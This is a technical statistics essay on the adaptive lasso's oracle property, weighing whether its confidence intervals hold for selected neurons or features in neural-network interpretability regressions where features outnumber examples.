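1. The expected behaviour score is exactly a linear function of the candidate features.
2. The errors are independent, with mean zero and the same variance. Independence is not essential, since *Oracle Properties and Finite Sample Inference of the Adaptive Lasso* (2013) extends the result to time series regression. The paired rows in the H-Neurons data would still need an argument of their own.
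3. The number of features $p$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. The proof handles null features one at a time, and a fixed number of vanishing probabilities has a vanishing sum. With many features the sum can be large at any realistic $n$. In the uncorrelated example, 5,000 null features at $n = 10{,}000$ would produce about 127 false selections, because a penalty of $n^{1/4}$ takes no account of $p$.
4. $X^{\top}X/n$ approaches a positive definite matrix, which means that no feature is an exact linear combination of others. When $p$ exceeds $n$, as in the H-Neurons regression, the sample matrix is never positive definite.
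5. The initial estimator is consistent. Zou showed that its errors may shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ if the penalty conditions change to match, but left open how to find such an estimator when $p$ exceeds $n$.
6. The true coefficients stay fixed as $n$ grows.

The coefficients for a trained model do not change when a researcher collects more questions, but assuming fixed coefficients makes the theorem's guarantee *pointwise*. For any given set of true coefficients, there is a sample size beyond which the selection is right with probability above, say, 99%. That sample size depends on the coefficients, which the researcher does not know, and it has no upper bound across all possible coefficients, because a nonzero coefficient can be arbitrarily small. The theorem does not provide a *uniform* guarantee, in which one sample size would suffice for all sets of coefficients.

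Fan and Li compared the oracle property to an example by Joseph Hodges that shows how weak a pointwise guarantee can be. Hodges's estimator of a mean, given $n$ measurements with variance one, is the sample average if that average is at least $n^{-1/4}$ in absolute value, and zero otherwise. If the true mean is zero, the estimate is exactly right with probability tending to one. If the true mean is any other fixed number, the sample average eventually stays above the cutoff in absolute value, and the estimator becomes as accurate as the sample average. But for a true mean of 0.05, the cutoff drops below the truth only after 160,000 measurements, and for 0.005, only after 1.6 billion. The adaptive lasso has the same weakness near its own cutoff. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* (Pötscher and Schneider, 2008) proves that the distribution of its estimates there can be far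 from normal.

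## The case that the guarantee survives when features outnumber examples

Zou's theorem assumes a fixed number of features $p$, but other oracle theorems allow $p$ to grow with the number of examples $n$, sometimes much faster than $n$. A defender of intervals for selected features can cite these theorems, as well as an argument that naive intervals can be valid even when the selected set is wrong.

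### The first estimate when p exceeds n

The adaptive lasso's weights require a consistent initial estimator, which Zou acknowledged is "nontrivial" to find when $p$ exceeds $n$.

Least squares does not provide one, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Adding any vector $v$ with $Xv = 0$ to the coefficients leaves every fitted value unchanged. With 2,000 examples and 348,160 neurons, as in the H-Neurons study if we count each response once, these vectors form a space of at least 346,160 dimensions.

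Logistic regression has a different problem. If the $n$ rows of $X$ are linearly independent, which is typical when $p$ is much larger than $n$, some $\beta$ solves $x_i^{\top}\beta = 1$ for every "yes" example and $x_i^{\top}\beta = -1$ for every "no" example. This $\beta$ separates the two classes perfectly. Multiplying it by a constant $c$ gives the data a likelihood of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-c}}\right)^{n},$$

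which keeps rising toward 1 as $c$ grows and never gets there. So no maximum-likelihood estimate exists. The same would happen if a coin flip had decided each label, so perfect separation in such data is no sign that the features carry information.

Zou suggested ridge regression as a practical substitute but left open whether it is consistent, and in general it isn't. When $p$ exceeds $n$, a ridge estimate is a linear combination of the $n$ rows of $X$. With independent features and a tiny penalty, it recovers on average only about $n/p$ of each true coefficient, which is 0.6% for 2,000 examples and 348,160 neurons.

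However, the initial estimates don't have to be accurate as long as they are clearly larger for relevant features than for null ones. For example, if they are all too small by the same factor, the adaptive weights are all too large by the same factor, and a smaller $\lambda$ compensates exactly.

### Oracle theorems with a growing number of features

Fan and Peng (2004) had a good reason to let $p$ grow in *Nonconcave penalized likelihood with a diverging number of parameters*. They pointed out that when $p$ is fixed, applying Hodges's cutoff of $n^{-1/4}$ to each coefficient separately is enough for the oracle property, even though this ignores the correlations among the features. They therefore wondered whether the property Fan and Li had proved was "an artifact of the finite-parameter formulation".

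Fan and Peng's theorem, for Fan and Li's type of penalty, gives the oracle property if $p^5/n \to 0$, or $p^3/n \to 0$ in refined versions for models such as logistic regression. It also requires the smallest nonzero coefficient to become much larger than the penalty level, which must itself be much larger than $\sqrt{p/n}$. This *minimum-signal condition* requires every nonzero coefficient to be large enough to distinguish reliably from zero. Fan and Peng concede that their version "seems artificial" but say that the oracle property needs it. The condition holds automatically when $p$ and the coefficients are fixed, so Zou did not have to state it.

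The theorem's condition is a limit, so it sets no maximum $p$ for a particular sample, but the cube root of $n$ is only 12.6 when $n = 2{,}000$, so the theorem is about regressions with few candidates. Fan and Peng also proved that the sandwich formula for standard errors is consistent when $p^5/n \to 0$. In their simulation with 800 observations and 16 candidates, estimates of the smallest nonzero coefficient, 1/3, had a standard deviation of 0.063, but the median standard error from the formula was only 0.034.

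Zou and Zhang (2009), in *On the adaptive elastic-net with a diverging number of parameters*, allowed much faster growth. Their estimator adds a ridge penalty to the adaptive lasso, and the theorem covers the adaptive lasso itself as the case with no ridge penalty. If $p$ grows like $n^{\nu}$, any $\nu$ below 1 will do, provided that the exponent in the weights satisfies

$$\gamma > \frac{2\nu}{1-\nu} .$$

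The exponent $\gamma$ has to increase as $\nu$ approaches 1 because the initial estimate, whose total squared error is of order $p/n$, separates relevant from null features less clearly, so the weights have to magnify the difference. For $\nu = 0.5$, $\gamma$ must exceed 2. For $\nu = 0.9$, which at $n = 2{,}000$ means about 935 candidates, it must exceed 18, and the adaptive lasso then essentially either leaves a coefficient unchanged or sets it to zero. The theorem also requires the eigenvalues of $X^{\top}X/n$ to stay above a positive constant, which is impossible once $p$ exceeds $n$. For larger $p$, Zou and Zhang discuss screening the features first and applying their method to those that remain.

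*Adaptive Lasso for Sparse High-Dimensional Regression Models* (Huang, Ma and Zhang, 2008) contains the result that best fits interpretability. It shows that the adaptive lasso has the oracle property if a reasonable initial estimator is available, and that *marginal regression*, which regresses the score on each feature separately, is good enough under *partial orthogonality*. Partial orthogonality means that null features are only weakly correlated with relevant ones, although correlations within each group can be strong. The number of candidates can then grow exponentially in a power of $n$. For example, 348,160 candidates is about $e^{12.8}$, and 12.8 is close to the cube root of $n = 2{,}000$.

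To see what partial orthogonality does, consider what marginal regression estimates. For standardised features with correlations $\rho_{jk}$, the marginal coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j + \sum_{k \ne j} \rho_{jk}\,\beta_k .$$

For a null feature, the first term is zero and partial orthogonality keeps the sum small. Without partial orthogonality, marginal regression can rank null features above relevant ones. In Zou's four-variable example, each of the three relevant features has a marginal coefficient of $5.6\,(1 - 2 \times 0.39) = 1.2$, while the null feature has one of $5.6 \times 3 \times 0.23 = 3.9$. An adaptive lasso with weights computed from these coefficients would penalize the null feature least.

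Marginal regression can also miss a relevant feature. If $\beta_1 = -0.8$, $\beta_2 = 1$ and the correlation between the features is 0.8, the marginal coefficient of $x_1$ is zero, and its penalty weight will be very large. The case for the guarantee therefore also requires the assumption that relevant features don't cancel each other out in this way.

A second route uses the lasso itself as the initial estimator. Zhou, van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009), in *Adaptive Lasso for High Dimensional Regression and Gaussian Graphical Modeling*, proved that the two-stage procedure selects consistently in high dimensions under *restricted eigenvalue conditions*. In a common form, such a condition requires a constant $\phi > 0$ such that, for every set $S$ of $s$ features,

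$$\frac{\|Xv\|_2^2}{n} \ \ge\ \phi^2\,\|v_S\|_2^2 \quad\text{whenever}\quad \sum_{j \notin S}|v_j| \le 3\sum_{j \in S}|v_j| .$$

Zou assumes that $X^{\top}X/n$ approaches a positive definite matrix, which rules out $Xv = 0$ for every nonzero $v$. The restricted version rules it out only for vectors concentrated on a few features. The lasso's estimation error is typically such a vector, because the penalty keeps most coefficients at zero, so other vectors matter little. Two identical features still violate the restricted condition, because $Xv = 0$ when $v$ is 1 for one of them, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere.

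*Estimation and Selection via Absolute Penalized Convex Minimization* (Huang and Zhang, 2012) studies weighted lasso estimators for general convex losses, including logistic regression, and versions that repeat the adaptive step several times. Yes-or-no scores are therefore not a fundamental obstacle, even though the maximum-likelihood weights are unavailable.

Later work has mostly weakened the conditions on correlations. *Sorted Concave Penalized Regression*, for instance, bounds the errors for a family of concave penalties under only a restricted eigenvalue condition, but it still adds a minimum-signal condition to select the right set of features.

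### The price of more candidates

How large a coefficient has to be is easiest to calculate when the features are orthogonal. At most $n$ columns of length $n can be orthogonal to each other, so orthogonality is an idealisation when $p > n$, but it is a useful best case.

Let each feature have variance one and let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimate of each coefficient then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. For a null feature, the probability that the estimate lies more than $t$ standard errors from zero falls roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$. With $p$ null features, the largest estimate is therefore near the point where $p\,e^{-t^2/2} = 1$, which is

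$$t = \sqrt{2\log p} .$$

The table gives this threshold for several numbers of candidates, including the 32,768 SAE latents per layer used by Yin and colleagues and the 1,769,472 neurons in the study of invented references. The third column converts the threshold into a coefficient at $n = 2{,}000$, in noise standard deviations per standard deviation of the feature. The last column shows how many null features would pass a fixed cutoff of 3 standard errors.

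| Candidates | Threshold in standard errors | Coefficient at n = 2,000 | Nulls beyond 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 0.048 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 0.083 | 2.7 |
| 32,768 | 4.56 | 0.102 | 88 |
| 348,160 | 5.05 | 0.113 | 940 |
| 1,769,472 | 5.36 | 0.120 | 4,777 |

The defender's best argument is probably that the required cutoff rises slowly with the number of candidates. The right cutoff for 348,160 candidates is only 2.4 times as high as a conservative cutoff for ten, although the lower cutoff would be useless for the larger set. Since standard errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, a researcher can compensate for 35,000 times as many candidates with about 5.5 times as many examples.

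The same calculation gives a replacement for the previous section's penalty of $n^{1/4}$, which would select about 23,000 of 348,160 null features at $n = 2{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$. For $\gamma = 1$ and uncorrelated features, the penalty that puts the cutoff at $\sqrt{2\log p}$ standard errors is $\lambda_n = 4\log p$, or 51 here. Zou used a penalty of this kind in a result about estimating $n$ unknown means from one noisy measurement each, where the cutoff is $\sqrt{2\log n}$. With $\lambda_n = 4\log p$, Zou's upper condition, $\lambda_n/\sqrt n \to 0$, requires only that $\log p$ grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$, which is why $p$ can grow exponentially.

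But a coefficient exactly at the threshold has only an even chance of being selected. If the true model contains 35 neurons (about as many as Gao and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B), a 99% chance of finding all of them requires each coefficient to be about 8.5 standard errors from zero, or 0.19 noise standard deviations. Together, 35 uncorrelated features with coefficients of that size would explain 56% of the variance in the behaviour score, so the minimum-signal condition assumes a lot about how predictable the behaviour is. Even with coefficients this large, there is about a 14% chance that at least one null feature is selected.

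These numbers also affect which interval a defender of the guarantee should choose. With $\gamma = 1$ and the cutoff at $t$ standard errors, the adaptive lasso shrinks an estimate that is $z$ standard errors from zero by $t^2/z$ standard errors. For $t = 5.05$ and $z = 8.5$, the shrinkage is 3 standard errors, and an interval of the usual width around the shrunken estimate would have coverage of roughly 20%. Under the theorem, this bias disappears in the limit, but it is still large at $n = 2{,}000$. Refitting by least squares on the selected features removes it, so the case for the intervals is much stronger if they come from the refit.

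### How many relevant features the theorems allow

The threshold calculation assumed that the only noise is the noise in the score. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) showed in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* that having many relevant features creates a second source of noise for the ordinary lasso. They studied *linear sparsity*, in which the number of relevant features $s$ is a constant fraction of $p$, however small, and $n$ grows in proportion to $p$. Their features were independent, which should make selection easy. They proved that the lasso still cannot find most of the relevant features while keeping the share of false selections near zero. This holds for every choice of penalty, however strong the signals are, and even when there is no noise in the score.

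One of their simulations had 1,010 examples and 1,000 features. The 200 relevant features each had a coefficient of 4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. These signals are so strong that the 200 largest least-squares estimates almost certainly belong to the relevant features. Even so, as the penalty decreased, the lasso selected its first irrelevant feature after finding only about 32 relevant ones on average. By the time it had found all 200, about 15% of the features it had selected were irrelevant.

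Null features enter because the lasso shrinks the coefficients of the relevant ones. Suppose that the lasso has selected the $s$ relevant features and shrunk each coefficient by about $\lambda$. The unexplained remainder then has a variance of about $s\lambda^2$, even if the score contains no noise. A null feature's covariance with this remainder is random, with a standard deviation of about $\lambda\sqrt{s/n}$. The feature enters if the covariance exceeds $\lambda$, which is about $\sqrt{n/s}$ standard deviations. With $n = 1{,}010$ and $s = 200$, this is only 2.2, so about 20 of the 800 null features should enter. In the simulations, between 22 and 54 entered, so this rough argument gives the right order of magnitude.

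To keep all $p$ null features out, $\sqrt{n/s}$ must exceed $\sqrt{2\log p}$, or

$$s < \frac{n}{2\log p} .$$

Su and colleagues quote the same bound for earlier theorems on exact recovery, which their results do not contradict. For 2,000 examples and 348,160 candidates, the bound is about 78 relevant features. Beyond it, the lasso can miss many of the relevant features. For example, with 300 examples for every 1,000 features and 15% of the features relevant, the lasso can never find more than about 68% of the relevant ones, however strong they are.

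The adaptive lasso shrinks strong coefficients less, so it leaves less of their effect in the residuals and should reduce this problem. In the simulation, its weights could have come from least squares, because $n$ was slightly larger than $p$. But when $p$ is far larger than $n$, the initial estimates often come from an ordinary lasso, and any relevant feature it misses gets a penalty weight so large that the second lasso excludes it.

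### Bootstrap intervals for the adaptive lasso

Chatterjee and Lahiri proposed another way to deal with the shrinkage, the *residual bootstrap*. The researcher fits the adaptive lasso, collects the residuals and subtracts their mean. The researcher then draws from these residuals with replacement and adds the draws to the fitted values, creating an artificial dataset whose "true" coefficients are the adaptive lasso estimates. The researcher refits the adaptive lasso, including its initial estimate, on many such datasets and uses the errors of the new estimates to build an interval for the real data. The interval corrects for shrinkage because the artificial estimates are shrunk in the same way as the real one.

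They proved that this works for $p > n$, with the lasso as a possible initial estimator. If $p$ grows like $n^a$, the noise needs somewhat more than $2a + 3$ finite moments, so extreme errors must be rare enough. For 348,160 candidates and 2,000 examples, $a$ is about 1.7, which makes this requirement mild. Two other requirements are harder to meet. Every nonzero coefficient must stay above a fixed positive bound in absolute value, and the initial estimate's maximum error across all $p$ features must be of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. The result doesn't cover intervals for individual null features.

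Their simulations compared the bootstrap with intervals based on the oracle normal distribution. The table shows nominal 90% intervals for a coefficient of 4, with noise of standard deviation 1.

| n | p | Oracle normal: coverage | Length | Bootstrap: coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 15.8% | 0.05 | 91.8% | 0.407 |
| 60 | 100 | 15.4% | 0.064 | 89.4% | 0.536 |
| 200 | 80 | 6.4% | 0.017 | 92.8% | 0.252 |
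| 200 | 500 | 9.8% | 0.017 | 88.0% | 0.253 |

The interval lengths in the oracle columns look wrong. If they were right, the columns would be almost conclusive evidence against the oracle properties. The oracle distribution implies a 90% interval about 0.44 long at $n = 60$ and 0.24 long at $n = 200$. The printed lengths are smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, as though the calculation had divided by $\sqrt n$ twice. Intervals that narrow would have coverage of about 16% and 9% even around an unbiased estimate, which is close to what the table reports. The low coverage is therefore probably due to a mistake in the width, and a defender of the oracle properties can reasonably set these figures aside.

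The bootstrap results are encouraging, including those with more features than examples, but they depend on how the penalties are chosen. The table uses penalties fixed by a formula. When Chatterjee and Lahiri chose the penalties by cross-validation, with 60 examples and 100 features, coverage for the same coefficient fell to 64% with one version of the bootstrap and 51% with another. With 10 features, cross-validation caused no comparable drop. In the H-Neurons study, the penalty came from a search that also used the outcome of an intervention, and no theorem here covers that procedure.

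### Naive intervals when the selected set hardly varies

All the oracle theorems require the selected set to be correct. *In Defense of the Indefensible* (Zhao, Shojaie and Witten, 2017) points out that a naive interval doesn't need the correct set, as long as the lasso would select the same set in nearly every sample.

For example, with orthogonal features, 2,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, each coefficient estimate has a standard error of 0.022. If the lasso cutoff is 0.15, a feature with a coefficient of 0.3 lies nearly seven standard errors above it, so the lasso practically always selects that feature. A feature with a coefficient of 0.01 lies more than six standard errors below the cutoff, so the lasso practically never selects it. The lasso therefore makes the same selection practically every time, although that selection is wrong because it omits a relevant feature.

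To make this precise, Zhao and colleagues defined the *noiseless lasso*, the solution that the lasso would give if it could use the expected score of each example in place of the observed one. For a given $X$ and $\lambda$, the noiseless lasso selects a fixed set. They proved that under their conditions the ordinary lasso selects this same set with probability tending to one, and that naive intervals then have the right coverage in the limit. Apart from the usual restrictions on noise and correlations, the conditions are these:

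- The penalty $\lambda$ is somewhat larger than $\sqrt{\log p / n}$, and the researcher sets it without looking at the scores.
- There is a gap in the coefficients. Strong ones exceed $3\lambda\sqrt{s}/\phi^2$, where $\phi$ comes from a version of the restricted eigenvalue condition. Weak ones that the noiseless lasso selects are at most of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, and those that it leaves out have little combined effect.
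- The penalty is not too close to a value at which some feature enters or leaves the noiseless selection.

The second condition is weaker than a minimum-signal condition because it allows small nonzero coefficients, which are surely common in neural networks. But it requires a wide gap. For 348,160 candidates, 2,000 examples, 35 relevant features and $\phi = 1$, a strong coefficient would have to exceed about 1.4 noise standard deviations. The constants in such theorems are usually conservative. Zhao and colleagues also note that stricter conditions on the features would remove the gap.

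The intervals are for submodel coefficients, and in one of the paper's examples a null feature has a submodel coefficient of 0.94. A defender who reads the intervals as statements about full-model coefficients must again assume that the selection is right, or at least that the omitted relevant features are uncorrelated with the selected ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested naive 95% intervals on simulated data with 100 features and 300 to 500 examples. One feature had a coefficient of 1 and four had coefficients of 0.1. With a penalty that did not depend on the scores, coverage ranged from 94.2% to 97.7% across all 36 settings. When the lasso selected any features, it selected the most common set at least 99.6% of the time. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the selected set varied more, and coverage ranged from 90.7% to 97.4%.

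These results confirm the argument under favorable conditions. The fixed penalty was at least about 0.35, several times the size of the weak coefficients, so the recurring set presumably contained only the one strong feature. There were also fewer candidate features than examples. Zhao and colleagues "do not advocate" the naive approach in most practical settings. They expect it to do poorly in small or moderate samples or when the assumptions fail, but consider it potentially viable for very large datasets.

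The theorem covers the ordinary lasso with a linear model, and the paper leaves logistic regression to future work. The adaptive lasso would need a further argument, because its weights depend on the noisy scores and could make the selection vary even when $\lambda$ is fixed. The theorem also treats the features as fixed, but a new sample of questions brings new activations, so the argument would have to allow for random features.

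### What a defender has to assert

For full-model coefficients, with 2,000 examples and 348,160 neurons, the defence comes down to the following claims:

- A linear formula in the neurons gives the expected score, or a logistic one if the score is a label, and the errors are independent and rarely extreme.
- No more than a few dozen neurons have nonzero coefficients.
- Each of those coefficients is at least about 0.2 noise standard deviations, and no others are nonzero.
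- Null neurons are only weakly correlated with relevant ones, or some other initial estimator reliably separates the two groups.
- The penalty follows a rule that takes account of $p$ and that the researcher fixed in advance, and the intervals come from a refit or a bootstrap.

For submodel coefficients, a weaker version of the third claim is enough. Some coefficients can be small but nonzero if a clear gap separates them from the large ones and the selected set is stable.

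The researcher controls only whether the last claim holds. Correlations among activations can be measured, but the claims about coefficient size concern the same quantities that the regression is meant to estimate. A coefficient whose true value is 0.11 noise standard deviations is almost exactly at the threshold for 348,160 candidates, and these theorems do not guarantee the coverage of its interval.

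## The case that the guarantee misleads for effects near the selection threshold

The guarantees in the previous section are not useful for a coefficient close to the selection threshold. In a series of papers, the statisticians Hannes Leeb, Benedikt Pötscher and Ulrike Schneider argue that this is an important limitation. At every sample size, some possible coefficients lie near the threshold, where a 95% interval based on the oracle properties can miss the true value far more than 5% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because the threshold moves as the sample grows.

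### Pointwise and uniform guarantees

Let $\theta$ be the true coefficient and $C_n$ an interval computed from $n$ examples. A pointwise 95% guarantee says that

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_\theta(\theta \in C_n) \ge 0.95 \quad\text{for each fixed } \theta ,$$

and a uniform one says that

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\theta}\, P_\theta(\theta \in C_n) \ge 0.95 .$$

The infimum is the lowest coverage over all possible coefficients at a given sample size. A researcher with 2,000 examples and an unknown coefficient needs to know this value.

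Hodges's estimator shows how far coverage at a given sample size can fall below its limit. It returns the average of $n$ measurements with variance one if the average's absolute value is at least $n^{-1/4}$, and zero otherwise. Let the interval be the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors in the first case and the single point 0 in the second. For any fixed nonzero mean, coverage tends to 95% as $n$ grows. But at $n = 10{,}000$ the cutoff is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01, so a true mean of 0.05 lies five standard errors below the cutoff. The estimator then returns zero in all but about three samples in ten million, and the interval misses the true mean. The estimator's mean squared error is about 25 times that of the plain average.

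With 160,000 measurements the cutoff falls to 0.05, and the means with the largest errors are smaller too. A mean of 0.025 is ten standard errors below the cutoff, and the squared error there is 100 times that of the average. The worst-case squared error relative to the average's therefore grows with the sample, even though the problem eventually disappears for any fixed mean. Pötscher (2007), in *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large*, credits several papers from 1985 to 1995 with observing that the worst-case coverage of this interval tends to zero.

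Leeb and Pötscher (2007) see the oracle property as the same phenomenon as Hodges' estimator, as their title, *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, suggests. They note that much older procedures also have the property, such as choosing a model by the Bayesian information criterion and then fitting it by maximum likelihood. They also cite a theorem by Hájek and Le Cam that limits how small an estimator's worst-case error can be near any parameter value. This limit applies to estimators with the oracle property, so they can't be as good as the oracle everywhere near zero. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) uses least squares or maximum likelihood estimates to construct versions of Hodges' estimator for several parameters, and proves that these also have the oracle property. The property alone is therefore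 weak evidence that a method produces good intervals.

### The exact distribution for one feature

Pötscher and Schneider derived the distribution of the adaptive lasso estimate at any sample size, without taking a limit. They assumed uncorrelated features, normal noise with a known standard deviation of 1, least-squares initial estimates and $\gamma = 1$. The method then treats each feature separately, so one feature is enough. If $\bar y$ is its least-squares estimate, the earlier formula for the adaptive lasso estimate becomes

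$$\hat\theta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |\bar y| \le \mu, \\ \bar y - \mu^2/\bar y & \text{if } |\bar y| > \mu . \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\mu$ corresponds to Zou's penalty through $\lambda_n = 2n\mu^2$.

The standard error of $\bar y$ is $1/\sqrt n$, and it is convenient to measure everything in standard errors. Let $t = \sqrt n\,\mu$ be the threshold and $\delta = \sqrt n\,\theta$ the true effect in these units. The estimate is exactly zero with probability $\Phi(t-\delta) - \Phi(-t-\delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability that the error $\sqrt n(\hat\theta - \theta)$ is at most $x$ is

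$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\delta}{2} + \sqrt{\Big(\frac{x+\delta}{2}\Big)^2 + t^2}\,\right) \quad\text{for } x \ge -\delta ,$$

with a minus sign in front of the root for $x < -\delta$.

This distribution is far from normal when the effect is near the threshold. If $\delta$ and $t$ are both 3, the estimate is zero with probability one half, and the error is then exactly −3. The other half of the probability is spread continuously from −3.

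Under *conservative* selection, $t$ converges to a finite limit as the sample grows, so the method always has some chance of selecting a null feature. That chance goes to zero under *consistent* selection, where $t$ grows without limit. The oracle properties require consistent selection.

To describe effects near the threshold, Pötscher and Schneider let the true coefficient vary with the sample size, so that they can study effects that are small for a sample of each size. Under consistent selection, the limits are as follows.

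| True effect δ, in standard errors | Probability of selection | Error, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at a fixed number | 0 | −δ, because the estimate is zero |
| Stays at a fixed fraction of t, below 1 | 0 | Grows without limit |
| Stays at a fixed multiple of t, above 1 | 1 | Grows without limit |
| Grows like t² | 1 | Normal, but shifted toward zero by t²/δ |
| Grows faster than t² | 1 | Standard normal, as in the oracle theorem |

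Consistent selection thus misses every effect of order $1/\sqrt n$. With $\mu = n^{-1/3}$, which satisfies Zou's conditions, the probability that the method selects a feature whose effect is two standard errors is 44% at $n = 100$, 0.4% at $n = 10{,}000$ and practically zero at a million. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level detects the same effect about 52% of the time at all three sample sizes.

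The middle rows matter more for intervals. An effect must exceed $t$ by a few standard errors for the adaptive lasso to find it reliably, but it must be much larger than $t^2$ before the estimate behaves as if the relevant features had been known. For effects between these two sizes, the method selects the right feature but gives a badly biased estimate.

The largest errors are of the same order as the selection threshold $\mu$, which under consistent selection shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. If the true effect is $\zeta\mu$, the error divided by $\mu$ tends to $-\zeta$ for effects below the threshold and $-1/\zeta$ for effects above it. The error is therefore largest at the threshold, where the estimate is too small by the whole effect. With $\mu = n^{-1/3}$, halving this worst-case error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for least squares.

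### Coverage with a threshold of three standard errors

In *Confidence Sets Based on Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Pötscher and Schneider (2008) used the distribution to derive exact coverage formulas. The table applies the same calculation to a threshold of 3 standard errors, with the interval $\hat\theta \pm 1.96$ standard errors for a selected feature. Unselected effects count as exactly zero. The shrinkage column shows how much the method shrinks an estimate that equals the true effect.

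| True effect | Shrinkage | Estimate is zero | Selected, but interval misses | Interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (to zero) | 97.7% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2 (to zero) | 84.1% | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 3 (to zero) | 50.0% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| 4 | 2.25 | 15.9% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 82.9% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 93.7% |

For effects below the threshold, nearly all of the failures come from missed selection. At 4 standard errors, shrinkage already causes more failures than missed selection does. At 6, the method selects the feature in 99.9% of samples, but the interval covers the effect in only 64%, and shrinkage causes nearly all of the shortfall. A researcher who saw the feature selected in every repetition of this experiment would have good reason to trust the selection but not the interval. Even at 30 standard errors,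 coverage is slightly below 95%.

The low figures at the top of the table partly reflect the convention of reporting unselected effects as zero. If the true effect is 0.01 standard errors, coverage is 0.3%, but hardly anyone would mind an error that small. Giving unselected effects an interval of ±1.96 standard errors fixes coverage for the smallest effects, but coverage is still only about 15% in the new worst case, an effect just above 1.96 standard errors.

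Refitting by least squares on the selected features removes the shrinkage. In the same example, coverage rises to 47.5% for an effect of 3, 81.6% for 4 and 95% for 6. This big improvement supports the previous section's preference for intervals from a refit. But the refit can't recover an effect that the method missed, and it overstates weak effects that happen to pass the threshold.

When features are correlated, a missed effect also distorts the intervals for the features that remain. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.5 and the selection drops the second, whose coefficient is 4 in units of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The refitted coefficient of the first feature absorbs half the missing effect, or 2 standard errors. Its 95% interval then covers the full-model coefficient only about 48% of the time, though it could still be valid for the submodel coefficient.

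### Why the data cannot reveal the right distribution

The error distribution depends on the unknown effect. Pötscher and Schneider prove that no estimate of this distribution, including one from a bootstrap, can be reliable for all effects near zero.

When the true coefficient is near zero, a tiny change in it can greatly change the probability that the adaptive lasso estimate is at or below it. With a threshold of 3 standard errors, this probability is 99.87% if the true coefficient is just above zero, because an estimate of zero is then below the truth. If the true coefficient is just below zero, an estimate of zero is above the truth, and the probability falls to 0.13%. No procedure can tell the two cases apart because they generate practically identical data, so any estimate of the probability must be wrong by about 0.5 in at least one of them.

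Their theorem shows that for any estimator of the distribution function, some coefficients near zero produce an error of almost this size with probability of about one half or more. If the estimator is consistent, the worst-case probability of such an error tends to one. The theorem covers every kind of bootstrap and subsampling.

Pötscher and Schneider acknowledge that an estimator that works pointwise is easy to construct. For instance, a researcher can test whether the coefficient is zero and use the limiting distribution that matches the result. Their argument therefore doesn't conflict with Chatterjee and Lahiri's theorem about the residual bootstrap, which assumes that every nonzero coefficient exceeds a fixed bound. Chatterjee and Lahiri's good simulation results for a coefficient of 4 don't show how well the bootstrap would work for a coefficient near the threshold.

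### A simulation with correlated features

The exact formulas require uncorrelated features, so Pötscher and Schneider also simulated correlated ones. Each dataset had 100 examples and four features, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and less between features further apart. The first two coefficients were 3 and 1.5, as in the design Zou used to check standard errors. The other two were both 0, both 0.1 or both 0.2, with 1,000 datasets for each case.

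With a threshold of $n^{-1/3} = 0.22$ and two null features, the results roughly matched the oracle properties. The adaptive lasso almost always set the null coefficients to zero, and its estimates looked fairly normal for the other two coefficients, which were about 26 and 12 standard errors from zero. When the null coefficients were raised to 0.1 or 0.2, between 0.8 and 1.7 standard errors from zero, the distributions of their estimates had a spike at zero and were clearly non-normal elsewhere.

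Choosing the penalty by cross-validation gave lighter penalties and fewer zeros, but the distributions for the small coefficients were still far from normal. Sample sizes of 60 and 200 led to similar results.

The study shows the shapes of distributions but does not report coverage. Effects this small are hard for any method to detect, but an interval can be valid without detecting the effect. In the same data, a least-squares interval from the regression on all four features covers a coefficient of 0.1 as often as it covers one of 3.

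### How wide an honest interval has to be

Statisticians call an interval *honest* if its coverage is at least the stated level for every possible value of the coefficient. They call an estimator *sparse* if it sets null coefficients to zero with probability tending to one, as the adaptive lasso does under the oracle conditions. Pötscher proved that an honest interval that contains a sparse estimate must be wide, even if it is not centred on the estimate.

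A true coefficient of $k/\sqrt n$ is $k$ standard errors from zero if the noise has standard deviation 1. Data from this coefficient are so similar to data from a zero coefficient that any event whose probability tends to zero under a zero coefficient also has a probability tending to zero here. A nonzero estimate is such an event, so the estimate is zero with probability tending to one. An interval that contains both the estimate and the true coefficient must then extend at least $k$ standard errors from zero. Since $k$ can be any number, an interval whose width is a fixed multiple of the standard error has worst-case coverage tending to zero.

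Pötscher and Schneider calculated that, for a single feature, when the threshold $t$ (measured in standard errors) is large, the shortest honest 95% interval around the adaptive lasso estimate extends about $t + 1.645$ standard errors in each direction. For a threshold of 3, this is 4.65 standard errors, or 2.4 times the 1.96 for least squares. Intervals around the ordinary lasso and around a simple cutoff rule need nearly the same width.

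Most of the honest interval's width is an allowance for bias, so the confidence level has relatively little influence on it. Going from 50% to 99% coverage widens the interval from about 3.0 to 5.3 standard errors on each side, while a least-squares interval would go from 0.67 to 2.58. The honest interval also applies to features that the adaptive lasso drops, so a researcher would have to report an interval from −4.65 to 4.65 standard errors where the method estimates exactly zero. In this one-feature problem there is no reason to do so, because the least-squares interval is also honest and is shorter.

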